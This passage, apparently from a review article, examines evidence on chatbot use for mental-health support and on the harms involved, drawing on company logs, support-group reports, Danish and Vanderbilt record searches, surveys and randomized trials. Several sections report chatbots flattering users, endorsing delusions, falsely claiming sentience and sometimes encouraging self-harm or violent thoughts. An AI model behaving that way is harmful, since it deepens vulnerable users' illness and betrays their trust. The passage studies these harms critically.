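The paper also reports that 47.8% of people who did not choose companionship as their main purpose had at least one such conversation. This figure and the 92.9% can both be correct only if at least 86% of donors had chosen companionship, compared with 11.8% of everyone surveyed. The 92.9% is therefore weak evidence of how common companionship is, even on a service designed around characters.

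### What the logs leave out

One company's logs cover only its own product. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed 354 people who used chatbots for emotional support. Of these, 74.3% used ChatGPT, so OpenAI's logs would miss about a quarter of them. Adding up figures from several companies would count some people more than once, because 28.8% used more than one platform. Within one company's logs, someone with separate work and personal accounts could be counted twice, and a couple sharing an account could be counted as one person.

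Logs do not contain a diagnosis either, unless the user mentions one, and a person's messages are a poor substitute for one. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had completed a standard depression questionnaire. A language model labelled 6,639 of their 187,093 conversations, or 3.5%, as about mental health, but the researchers did not check its labels against human judgements.

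Participants with at least moderate symptoms devoted an average of 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for the others. The groups clearly differ, but the difference is of little use for identifying individuals, because even participants with more symptoms spent about 94% of their conversations on other topics. The best program for predicting symptoms from language identified 49% of the people who had them. Of the people it flagged, 34% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants, so it did only slightly better than picking people at random. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that nobody should use such conversation histories for screening.

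Logs also don't show what happens after the conversation. A person who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot, entered hospital or died, and the log would look the same in each case. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources. The company acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would otherwise have asked.

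Companies also decide which figures to release. OpenAI published its estimates of emergencies in an announcement about improvements in its new model. There it described symptoms of depression as relatively common but didn't estimate how many users show them. Anthropic published its 6% figure in an article about reducing flattery in Claude's answers. Outsiders can't recalculate any of these figures with a different definition because the conversations are private.

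Anthropic has begun to allow some outside analysis. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR each chose their own questions and received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations. A similar arrangement could produce a much better estimate of how many people use chatbots for mental health support, without releasing any private messages. Researchers would need the share of users with at least one relevant conversation in a week, a month and a year, along with the sensitivity and specificity of the classifier used to identify those conversations.

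## Counting harm from reports and clinical records

Researchers have relied mainly on psychiatric notes and **spontaneous reports**, which people choose to submit because they suspect that a chatbot did harm, to learn what happened to people after their chatbot conversations. Both sources describe harm in some detail, but neither has yet provided a rate of harm.

### From a harmful episode to a counted case

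Before researchers can count a harmful episode, someone has to notice that a person is unwell, connect this with a chatbot, and tell a clinician or a register. Someone also has to write it down. So

cases counted = (harmful episodes × share noticed × share of those linked to a chatbot × share of those disclosed × share of those written down) + cases wrongly linked to a chatbot.

If half of the episodes that reached each of the four steps passed it, the count would include one episode in 16. If that share rose to 60% at every step, perhaps because clinicians had read about the problem, the count would roughly double even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

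Whether anyone notices a patient's chatbot use can depend on luck. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had grandiose delusions and heard voices. Her parents discovered how she had been using a chatbot only when they confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months. If they hadn't looked, her doctors might have recorded the same symptoms without mentioning a chatbot.

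Linking an episode to a chatbot takes judgement, because there is often another possible cause. The girl also had a fever and cold symptoms, and her doctors checked for physical illness. Shah and Morrin describe a case of drug-induced mania in which the chatbot was thought to be one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause. A register would count that patient only if its criteria included contributing causes as well as primary ones.

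Of the young users surveyed for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 63.3% had told nobody about their chatbot use, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician. The survey's figures also imply that about 70% of these users had not spoken to a clinician about their mental health in the previous six months.

Even patients in therapy often don't tell their therapist that they use a chatbot. Bernaerts and colleagues found that 35 of 42 Belgian students had not told their therapist. They also surveyed users from the general public, among whom 71 of 111 current patients (64%) and 92 of 104 former patients (88%) had not done so. The figure for current patients is the better guide, because some former patients may have finished therapy before they started using a chatbot.

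These percentages can't simply go into the formula, because they describe users in general, most of whom probably had nothing alarming to disclose. Someone in a severe episode might be more likely to come to a clinician's attention, because relatives step in, or less likely to mention the chatbot, because the beliefs it supports don't feel like symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

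Finally, the note has to contain enough detail. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, warns that "uses ChatGPT" gives little useful information. A researcher who found only those words could not tell whether the patient had been planning meals or discussing a conspiracy. The guide's example of a better note covers how long the patient uses the chatbot each day, for what purpose, and whether it has changed any important beliefs or treatment decisions.

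### 185 reports to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts sent to The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, a form on the group's website collected 137 responses from people describing their own experience and 100 from relatives, partners and others. After removing duplicates, empty responses and those with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. The group's chief executive is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London coded the accounts.

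Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%) described delusions. The first two raters had agreed on this for 70.8% of accounts, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.52. Kappa was higher for plain facts such as hospital admission (0.74) and lower for whether the person had developed a new mental illness (0.35). Raters can seldom tell from a short account how firmly someone held a belief, so other raters might have reached a noticeably different percentage.

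| Described in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Loss of insight into being ill | 22.1% | 60.0% | 40.5% |
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 33.0% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | 32.4% |

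Relatives may report more severe cases, and people who don't believe they are ill are unlikely to report themselves. The wording of the form also affected the figures. Relatives answered a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which probably raised that figure. The form had no question for them about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% includes only those they happened to mention. The overall figure of 32.4% for previous illness is therefore too low, and the 54.7% from first-hand accounts is a better guide.

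The form's failure to ask about earlier mental illness in second-hand accounts also weakens the finding that 44.9% of reports appeared to describe a new mental illness. Among second-hand accounts, the share was 58.9%.

Sixteen reports described involuntary admission to hospital, 11 described suicidal thoughts, three described suicide attempts, and four, each from a relative or someone else close to the person, described a death by suicide. Suicidal thoughts are vastly more common than deaths by suicide in the general population, so the ratio of 11 to four shows that the collection strongly over-represents the worst outcomes. Only eight accounts mentioned recovery, but people who recover quickly have less reason to look for a support group.

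The reports are more informative about the form harm takes. Among the 102 accounts with delusions, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 persecutory ones, and 47 a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Morrin and colleagues suggest that flattery by chatbots might explain why grandiose beliefs were so common. However, almost all of the excess over persecutory beliefs comes from second-hand accounts. Across all 185 reports, the counts were 41 grandiose and 23 persecutory in second-hand accounts, and 19 and 17 in first-hand ones.

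The researchers describe their results as preliminary signal detection, not an estimate of prevalence. Nobody knows how many harmed people saw the form, or how many of those filled it in. Even if every harmed person had responded, dividing the number of reports by the number of people who use chatbots for mental health support would give the wrong rate of harm, because many people who gave first-hand accounts had apparently started using the chatbot for something else. Only 30.5% of these accounts gave emotional support or mental health as a reason for using it, slightly fewer than gave creativity or leisure.

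### Conversations from 19 people

A transcript can show whether a relative's account of what a chatbot said is accurate. Moore and colleagues obtained their 19 chat logs through an advertised survey, referrals from journalists and The Human Line Project, so some people may appear in both studies. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

A language model labelled the 391,562 messages using the researchers' 28 codes. Its agreement with human raters on a sample of 560 was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and signs of flattery or excessive agreement in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Conversations tended to last much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship.

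When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings but in a small number of cases encouraged self-harm. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them. One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

The logs are strong evidence that chatbots have endorsed delusions in real conversations, including some that ended very badly. They can't show how unusual this behaviour is, because the study had no comparison group. Chatbots may just as often flatter people who stay well. Logs from people without delusions who used chatbots just as heavily would help test this, but they couldn't be used to estimate a rate of harm.

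### A search of ten million psychiatric notes

Clinical records have an advantage over both collections because researchers know how many patients the records cover. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched 10.7 million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings suggested by ChatGPT.

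The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and judged that 38 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have harmed their mental health. Their definition of such use included delusions that a chatbot had encouraged or that were about a chatbot, compulsive checking, calorie counting by people with eating disorders, and questions about suicide. The largest group was the 11 patients with delusions, followed by six with suicidality or self-harm and five with eating disorders.

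Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their condition, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. These counts don't show that harm was more common than benefit, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot supported a patient's delusion than that it explained a breathing exercise.

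The 38 patients are 0.07% of those whose records were searched, or about one in 1,400. The rate of harm among chatbot users could be higher or lower than this.

The 0.07% rate could be too low because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, the search terms included only one product name, and many of the 53,974 patients never used a chatbot. It could also be too high, because the notes can't show that any of the 38 patients would have been better off without the chatbot. The table shows how far the rate among patients who used chatbots could differ from 0.07% under invented assumptions.

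| Patients who used a chatbot | Share of the 38 whom it made worse | Share of all harmed patients found in the notes | Rate of harm among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 10% | 100% | 0.014% |

Better data on how many patients use chatbots would narrow this range, but few such estimates exist, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic. Bernaerts and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which 38% of 771 adults with a current or past mental health condition had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints. If even 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 2,700 people, but the notes mention chatbots for only 126. So most use probably went unrecorded, though staff may have been much more likely to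 record use that alarmed them.

Even an accurate rate for these patients would not apply to users in general, most of whom are not receiving psychiatric care. It would also leave out people who were harmed by a chatbot but never reached a psychiatric service.

Aarhus University's *New research* discusses the rising number of entries about harmful use under the heading "Only the tip of the iceberg". The search very probably missed cases, but there is no way to tell from it how many. Olsen and colleagues are more careful in the study itself, where they write that the results do not address the incidence of harm.

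### A second hospital and a narrower definition

Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States and found a rate of 0.013%, less than a fifth of the Danish figure. Much of the gap arises because they counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which would have excluded an eating disorder that a chatbot made worse. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions gives a rate of 0.020%, and with so few cases the remaining difference could be due to chance. Both figures could still be inaccurate, because they depend on what staff happened to ask and write down.

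The denominator also lowers the Vanderbilt rate. Only patients with a psychosis diagnosis could become cases, but the researchers divided by everyone who received mental health care. If 5% of those patients had a psychosis diagnosis, the rate among that 5% would be about 0.26%.

Seventeen of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients who had used AI in neutral ways. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, staff may take a fuller history during a first episode, when they are looking for what has changed, and so hear about chatbots more often.

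People having a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters thought that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

Vanderbilt's clinicians searched the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A hospital whose staff had noticed no such cases would be less likely to do this kind of study, so published rates may come from places with unusually many cases or unusually alert staff.

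Emergency departments probably see some of the most acute cases, but the published evidence from them appears to be mostly reports on individual patients, such as the 13-year-old girl and the man with drug-induced mania. Chatbot-related harm has no established diagnosis, so hospitals can't count cases by diagnosis code. Someone has to search the written notes, which leaves the same gaps as in Denmark.

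### Clinicians' impressions, complaints and news

Surveying clinicians avoids having to search their notes, but the answers are easy to misread. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, from the American Psychological Association, reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were becoming dependent and 15% said they were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

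The 15% is a share of psychologists, not patients. If each psychologist had 50 patients and each of the 15% had seen one case, only 0.3% of patients would be affected. The association invited a random sample, but the completion rate was 6.3%, and psychologists who had seen a striking case may have been more likely to reply. A New York Times inquiry has a similar limitation. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the newspaper, most of them negative.

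Complaint registers contain very few cases. The US Federal Trade Commission had received seven consumer complaints alleging that chatbots caused or amplified delusions and paranoia, according to the newsletter article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. In one, a woman said that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication. Few families dealing with a psychotic episode are likely to think of filing a consumer complaint, so the small number is weak evidence that such episodes are rare.

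Registers compiled from news can omit a study's limits and miscount cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that lists the Danish study as one entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, a study of 54,000 patients found that chatbots can worsen symptoms. The summary does not make clear that only 38 patients were possible cases, or that the study could not establish cause. Adding up the monitor's entries would count those 38 patients as one incident, and might count a single death more than once if it led to several news stories.

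Deaths by suicide are particularly likely to appear in more than one source. A bereaved family may contact a support group, speak to a journalist and sue the company, so adding up the three sources could count one death three times. Lawsuits can reveal conversations that nobody else has seen, but their claims about cause are allegations until a court tests them. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) warn that such cases are neither representative nor proof of causation. Of the 119 articles they reviewed, only seven focused on AI psychosis.

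### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have long relied on spontaneous reports, which can miss most adverse reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies that had looked intensively for drug reactions and compared the results with what people had reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

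These figures can't reliably correct a count of chatbot harm. If 82% of cases went unreported, the 185 reports to The Human Line Project would represent about 1,000 cases, and if 98% did, they would represent more than 9,000. There is no reason to expect the share for chatbots to fall within that range. Doctors have established channels for reporting a suspected drug reaction, whereas many people harmed by a chatbot may not know that any organization accepts reports. Some of the 185 reports may also describe illnesses that chatbots did not cause.

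Reporting also depends on who knows about the problem. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a review that had found a strong link between underreporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Training clinicians to ask about chatbots would therefore probably raise the number of recorded cases, even if harm stayed the same.

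News coverage can quickly increase the number of reports even when the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people every three months and 2% of them report it. If a widely covered lawsuit raises that share to 8%, reports will rise from 20 to 80. Some people may also reinterpret an old episode after reading about a similar one, and a few will blame a chatbot that had nothing to do with their illness.

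In most of the 86 reports to The Human Line Project that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Publicity is one possible explanation for this timing. Morrin and colleagues note that chatbot use was growing, and that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But the project's form opened in August, when people would have remembered recent episodes most easily and most needed help with them. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, though that period made up only 57% of the study. That could reflect a riskier model, more users or more attentive staff.

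Comparing the date each episode began with the date someone reported it would help separate these explanations. A harmful update should produce a cluster of episodes that begin soon after its release, whenever people report them. Publicity should also bring in reports of episodes that began months or years earlier.

Despite these weaknesses, spontaneous reports can reveal side effects that nobody expected. They did better at this than social media posts in the European WEB-RADR project. One common measure for finding such signals is the **proportional reporting ratio**:

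ratio = share of one product's reports that mention the problem ÷ share of other products' reports that mention it.

Suppose a register has 400 reports about chatbot A, of which 80 mention delusions, and 600 about other chatbots, of which 30 do. The shares are 20% and 5%, a ratio of 4, which would give investigators good reason to look more closely at chatbot A. But if chatbot A has 40 million users and the others have 3 million between them, there are two reports of delusions per million users of chatbot A and ten per million users of the others. The ratio compares the mix of complaints about each product, so it can be high for a product whose users report the problem less often.

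A register that accepts only reports about AI can compare one chatbot with another, but it can't show whether delusions are more common in reports about chatbots than in those about social media or video games. It also needs a consistent definition of a case. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues that psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with personal experience should agree on this definition before surveillance begins, for instance through a Delphi process, in which experts vote in repeated rounds. Hospitals could then ask a random sample of new patients the same questions about chatbots, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot was involved.

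## Whether chatbots helped or harmed the people who used them

Harm reports and psychiatric records describe people who became ill while using a chatbot, but they can't show how many would have become ill anyway. Estimating that requires comparing them with similar people who did not use a chatbot, or with the same people at another time. Much of the evidence quoted in public debate lacks this comparison.

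### Beliefs about other people

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support. Yam reports that for loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt, 19% said they do more to help, 14% said neither and 27% were unsure. Answers were similar for depression (36% hurt, 17% help) and more evenly split for stress (29% hurt, 22% help).

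Pew had found a few months earlier that one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, so most of these respondents were judging something they had never done. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots this way, yet 49% of that age group thought chatbots hurt lonely people. Some may have had bad experiences, and others may have been thinking of cases in the news.

Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) polled 496 Americans. Of these, 10% said that talking to chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said more lonely, 45% said it had made no difference, and 40% had never used one. Among users, about 17% said chatbots had made them less lonely and 8% said more lonely. The difference is only about 25 people, and users could not know how lonely they would have been without the chatbot.

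### Why people may like advice that does not help

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 91.7% of young users in RAND's survey found chatbot advice helpful, though most found it only somewhat helpful (66.7%) rather than very helpful (25.0%). The total was almost the same in RAND's earlier survey, at 92.7%, according to Scimex's *Young people are using AI for mental health advice*.

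Selection probably raises such ratings, because young people who expected nothing useful from a chatbot never asked it for advice and so had no advice to rate. Timing can also raise them. Suppose someone whose distress is usually 4 out of 10 consults ChatGPT on a night when it reaches 8. Their distress will probably have fallen by the weekend, whatever ChatGPT wrote, and they may credit the advice. Statisticians call this tendency of extreme values to move back towards the usual level **regression to the mean**.

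RAND's researchers suggest another explanation, that chatbots flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of flattery on 1,364 American adults. Over three weeks, some participants had 12 conversations about personal decisions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had none.

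People rated the flattering version as more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no better or worse than that of the other chatbot groups. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

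The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship. The trial is still a good reason not to treat ratings as a measure of benefit, because the flattering version would have come first in a satisfaction survey.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found another problem with ratings. They assigned 2,302 UK adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, participants rated how much better it had made them feel on a five-point scale. Those who had followed its advice gave ratings about one point higher than those who had not, and the gap was just as large in the hobbies group. People who follow advice may be more inclined to report improvement, or more ready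 to change their lives.

### Distress as a cause of chatbot use

In a survey of young Americans by Allem and colleagues, those who had used a chatbot for support in the past month were more likely to have marked symptoms of depression and anxiety. Chatbots may have worsened some users' symptoms. But symptoms may also have led people to use chatbots (**reverse causation**), or something else, such as a breakup, may have led to both.

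Reverse causation alone could produce a large association. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone, and 30% of young adults have marked symptoms. Suppose also that 40% of those with marked symptoms use a chatbot for support in a given month, compared with 21.4% of everyone else. Overall use is then 27%, as in the survey, and 44% of users have marked symptoms, compared with 25% of non-users.

Particle.news' *Study Links Frequent Personal Use of AI Chatbots to Higher Self-Reported Depression* describes a larger survey, of 20,847 American adults, in which more frequent personal use went with stronger symptoms, while use for work or school was not linked to depression. This is some evidence that time spent with AI is not the cause by itself, because heavy users at work should then have had more symptoms too. But the pattern fits reverse causation as well as it fits harm. People who feel low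 have a reason to confide in a chatbot, and may do so more often the worse they feel, but they have no particular reason to use one more for work.

Surveying the same people twice lets researchers account for how each person was doing at the start. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice. Those more engaged with chatbots tended to have less in-person contact and, through that, lower well-being. The pattern was the same among the 331 who were still using chatbots, so it was not due to people who had quit. However, a breakup between the surveys could cause someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

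### The illness expected without any effect

Thousands of people develop psychosis for the first time every week, and many of them now use chatbots. A reasonable working figure is 27 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, though the rate varies with age and country. Luettgau and colleagues put the number of ChatGPT users at about 800 million. If chatbots had no effect on psychosis, the expected number of first episodes among them would be

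800,000,000 × 27 ÷ 100,000 = 216,000 a year,

or about 590 a day. If one user in ten talked to ChatGPT about their feelings, some 21,600 of these people would have done so by coincidence. The true number would probably be higher, because people who are becoming ill have more to talk about.

The Human Line Project collected 185 accounts, fewer than a third of the cases expected in one day. That is far too few to demonstrate an excess, but it doesn't rule one out. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 10%, it would cause 21,600 additional episodes a year, and a voluntary register could miss nearly all of them.

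To find an excess of psychosis among chatbot users, researchers need to compare the observed number of cases with the number expected at the users' ages. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and chatbot users are younger than the population as a whole. Suppose a health service identifies every first episode among a million users and counts 330 in a year. At a general population rate of 27 per 100,000, it would expect 270, giving a ratio of observed to expected cases of 1.22. The difference of 60 is much larger than the 16 or so by which chance would typically move the count. But if the usual rate at the users' ages is 33 per 100,000, the expected number is 330, and there is no excess.

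Milder problems have a much higher background rate. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, roughly 6% to 8% of people in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, or crossed a clinical threshold, by the follow-up. This included about 140 people in the personal advice group, but the rate was similar among people who talked to a chatbot about hobbies, so personal advice was probably not the cause. The trial can't rule out a harm common to both kinds of conversation, because everyone in it talked to a chatbot.

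OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent also needs a background rate for comparison. Population surveys usually cover a longer period and often a wider range of thoughts. For example, RAND's researchers cite a 2023 CDC survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide. This is more than a hundred times OpenAI's figure, but the two differ in age group, time period and what they count.

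Even when the behaviour is the same, a yearly figure has to be converted:

share in a given week = share in a year × average number of weeks affected ÷ 52.

Suppose 1.5% of adults plan suicide at some point in a year. If each of them does so during only one week, about 0.03% would be planning suicide in any given week, and ChatGPT's users would appear to have five times the normal rate. If the planning recurs over five weeks, the weekly share is 0.14%, almost the same as OpenAI's figure. Some people planning suicide will also never mention it to a chatbot. A fair comparison would require asking random samples of users and similar non-users the same question about the same week.

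### Trials of therapy chatbots

Random assignment deals with both reverse causation and confounding, at least for common outcomes. The strongest results come from chatbots designed for treatment. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder were randomly assigned to either the chatbot or a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*).

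Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%. Its count of 106 participants includes only those who received Therabot. The 51% fall within that group includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. Therabot's estimated effect is the difference between that fall and the change in the waiting-list group. Even this comparison can overstate a treatment's benefit, since people who have been promised help may stop looking for it elsewhere.

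Other therapy chatbots have had smaller effects. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) found that anxiety, depression and well-being improved among distressed university students. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) describes the gains over 12 weeks as modest.

Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined trials of this kind and found that depression scores were 0.40 standard deviations lower with a chatbot across ten studies with 1,301 participants. For anxiety, the difference across eight studies was 0.03 and could easily be due to chance.

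These benefits may shrink in ordinary use. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that people use self-directed digital treatments much less in everyday life than in trials, where researchers send reminders.

### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

In a four-week trial in 2025, often cited as evidence about ChatGPT's effects on its users, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how engaging its voice was and what kind of conversation they had. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), these differences affected emotional dependence and problematic use. People who already trusted the chatbot, or found it socially attractive, became more dependent. But *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that no group went without a chatbot, so the trial can show which ways of using ChatGPT are better or worse, but not whether using it is better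 than not using it.

Later trials made other comparisons. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared people asked to talk to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them with people given a therapy app and people given neither. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with people and whether they talked to it about emotional matters or politics. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD).

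| Trial | People | Comparison | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 | ChatGPT or no intervention (plus a therapy app) | 3 weeks | Depression 0.44 SD lower with ChatGPT on one scale |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One talk about a problem or about hobbies | 2–3 weeks | No difference in well-being at follow-up |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Emotional or political conversations | 4 weeks | Emotional health 0.06 SD worse with emotional ones |
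| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Flattering or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Social satisfaction 0.20 SD lower with flattery |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after 14 days without AI |

The most favourable result, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations on one depression scale, is also the least secure. Kuta and colleagues compared 60 people in the ChatGPT group with 43 who received nothing, and everyone knew which group they were in. The result had a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time. A standard correction for the four comparisons between ChatGPT and no intervention raises the p-value to 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. On a second depression scale the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations, and neither that nor the changes in anxiety and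 well-being were statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of ordinary ChatGPT use, by using a browser extension to block 36 AI services. People who abstained for two weeks saw more people in person than those who abstained for one day, which supports the idea that chatbots can displace human contact. The groups also differed in loneliness, and this difference remained two weeks after the trial, but mood and general well-being did not clearly change at any point.

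The trial has two weaknesses. In the one-day group, who stood to earn much less, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the effect would look too large, though an analysis that allowed for dropout gave similar results. The trial may also have missed the people most dependent on AI, because everyone in it had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week.

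The two trials' results could both be correct, because their participants used AI for different purposes. Those in the smaller trial deliberately talked to ChatGPT about their problems. In the other trial, 84.4% of those who gave up AI had used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT could ease some people's low mood when they confide in it and still make people slightly lonelier when they ask it questions they would once have asked a colleague.

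Kirk and colleagues suspect that the small disadvantage they found for emotional conversations reflects a missed benefit rather than a harm. They compared both groups in the trial with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after a single conversation, and better after a month of political ones. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. The paper gives the political group's gain as 0.09 standard deviations with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate should be near the middle of that interval, so at least one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

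The researchers found clearer effects on attachment. Each person's ratings over time showed that 23.0% of participants found the chatbot less appealing as the weeks passed but were sadder when conversations ended. Discussing emotional matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot, instead of politics with a reserved one, raised the share of people with this pattern by about nine percentage points, or one more person in every 11. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of dependence. Relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health within the month.

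### Why a trial of 1,000 people can miss a serious harm

Suppose chatbots cause one user in 10,000 to develop psychosis within a year. That would be 80,000 people among 800 million users. If 1,000 people used a chatbot in a year-long trial, the chance of seeing even one such case would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

Nine out of ten such trials would find no harm. When none of *n* people are harmed, the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is about 3 ÷ *n*, a formula known as the **rule of three**. For 1,000 people, this is one in 333, thirty times the rate in question. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among their 147 participants, a result compatible with a rate of up to 2%.

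One case would not settle the matter either, because psychosis also occurs without chatbots. If *p*₁ is the yearly risk without a chatbot and *p*₂ the risk with one, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard. With risks of 27 and 37 per 100,000, the answer is about 500,000 people in each group, followed for a year.

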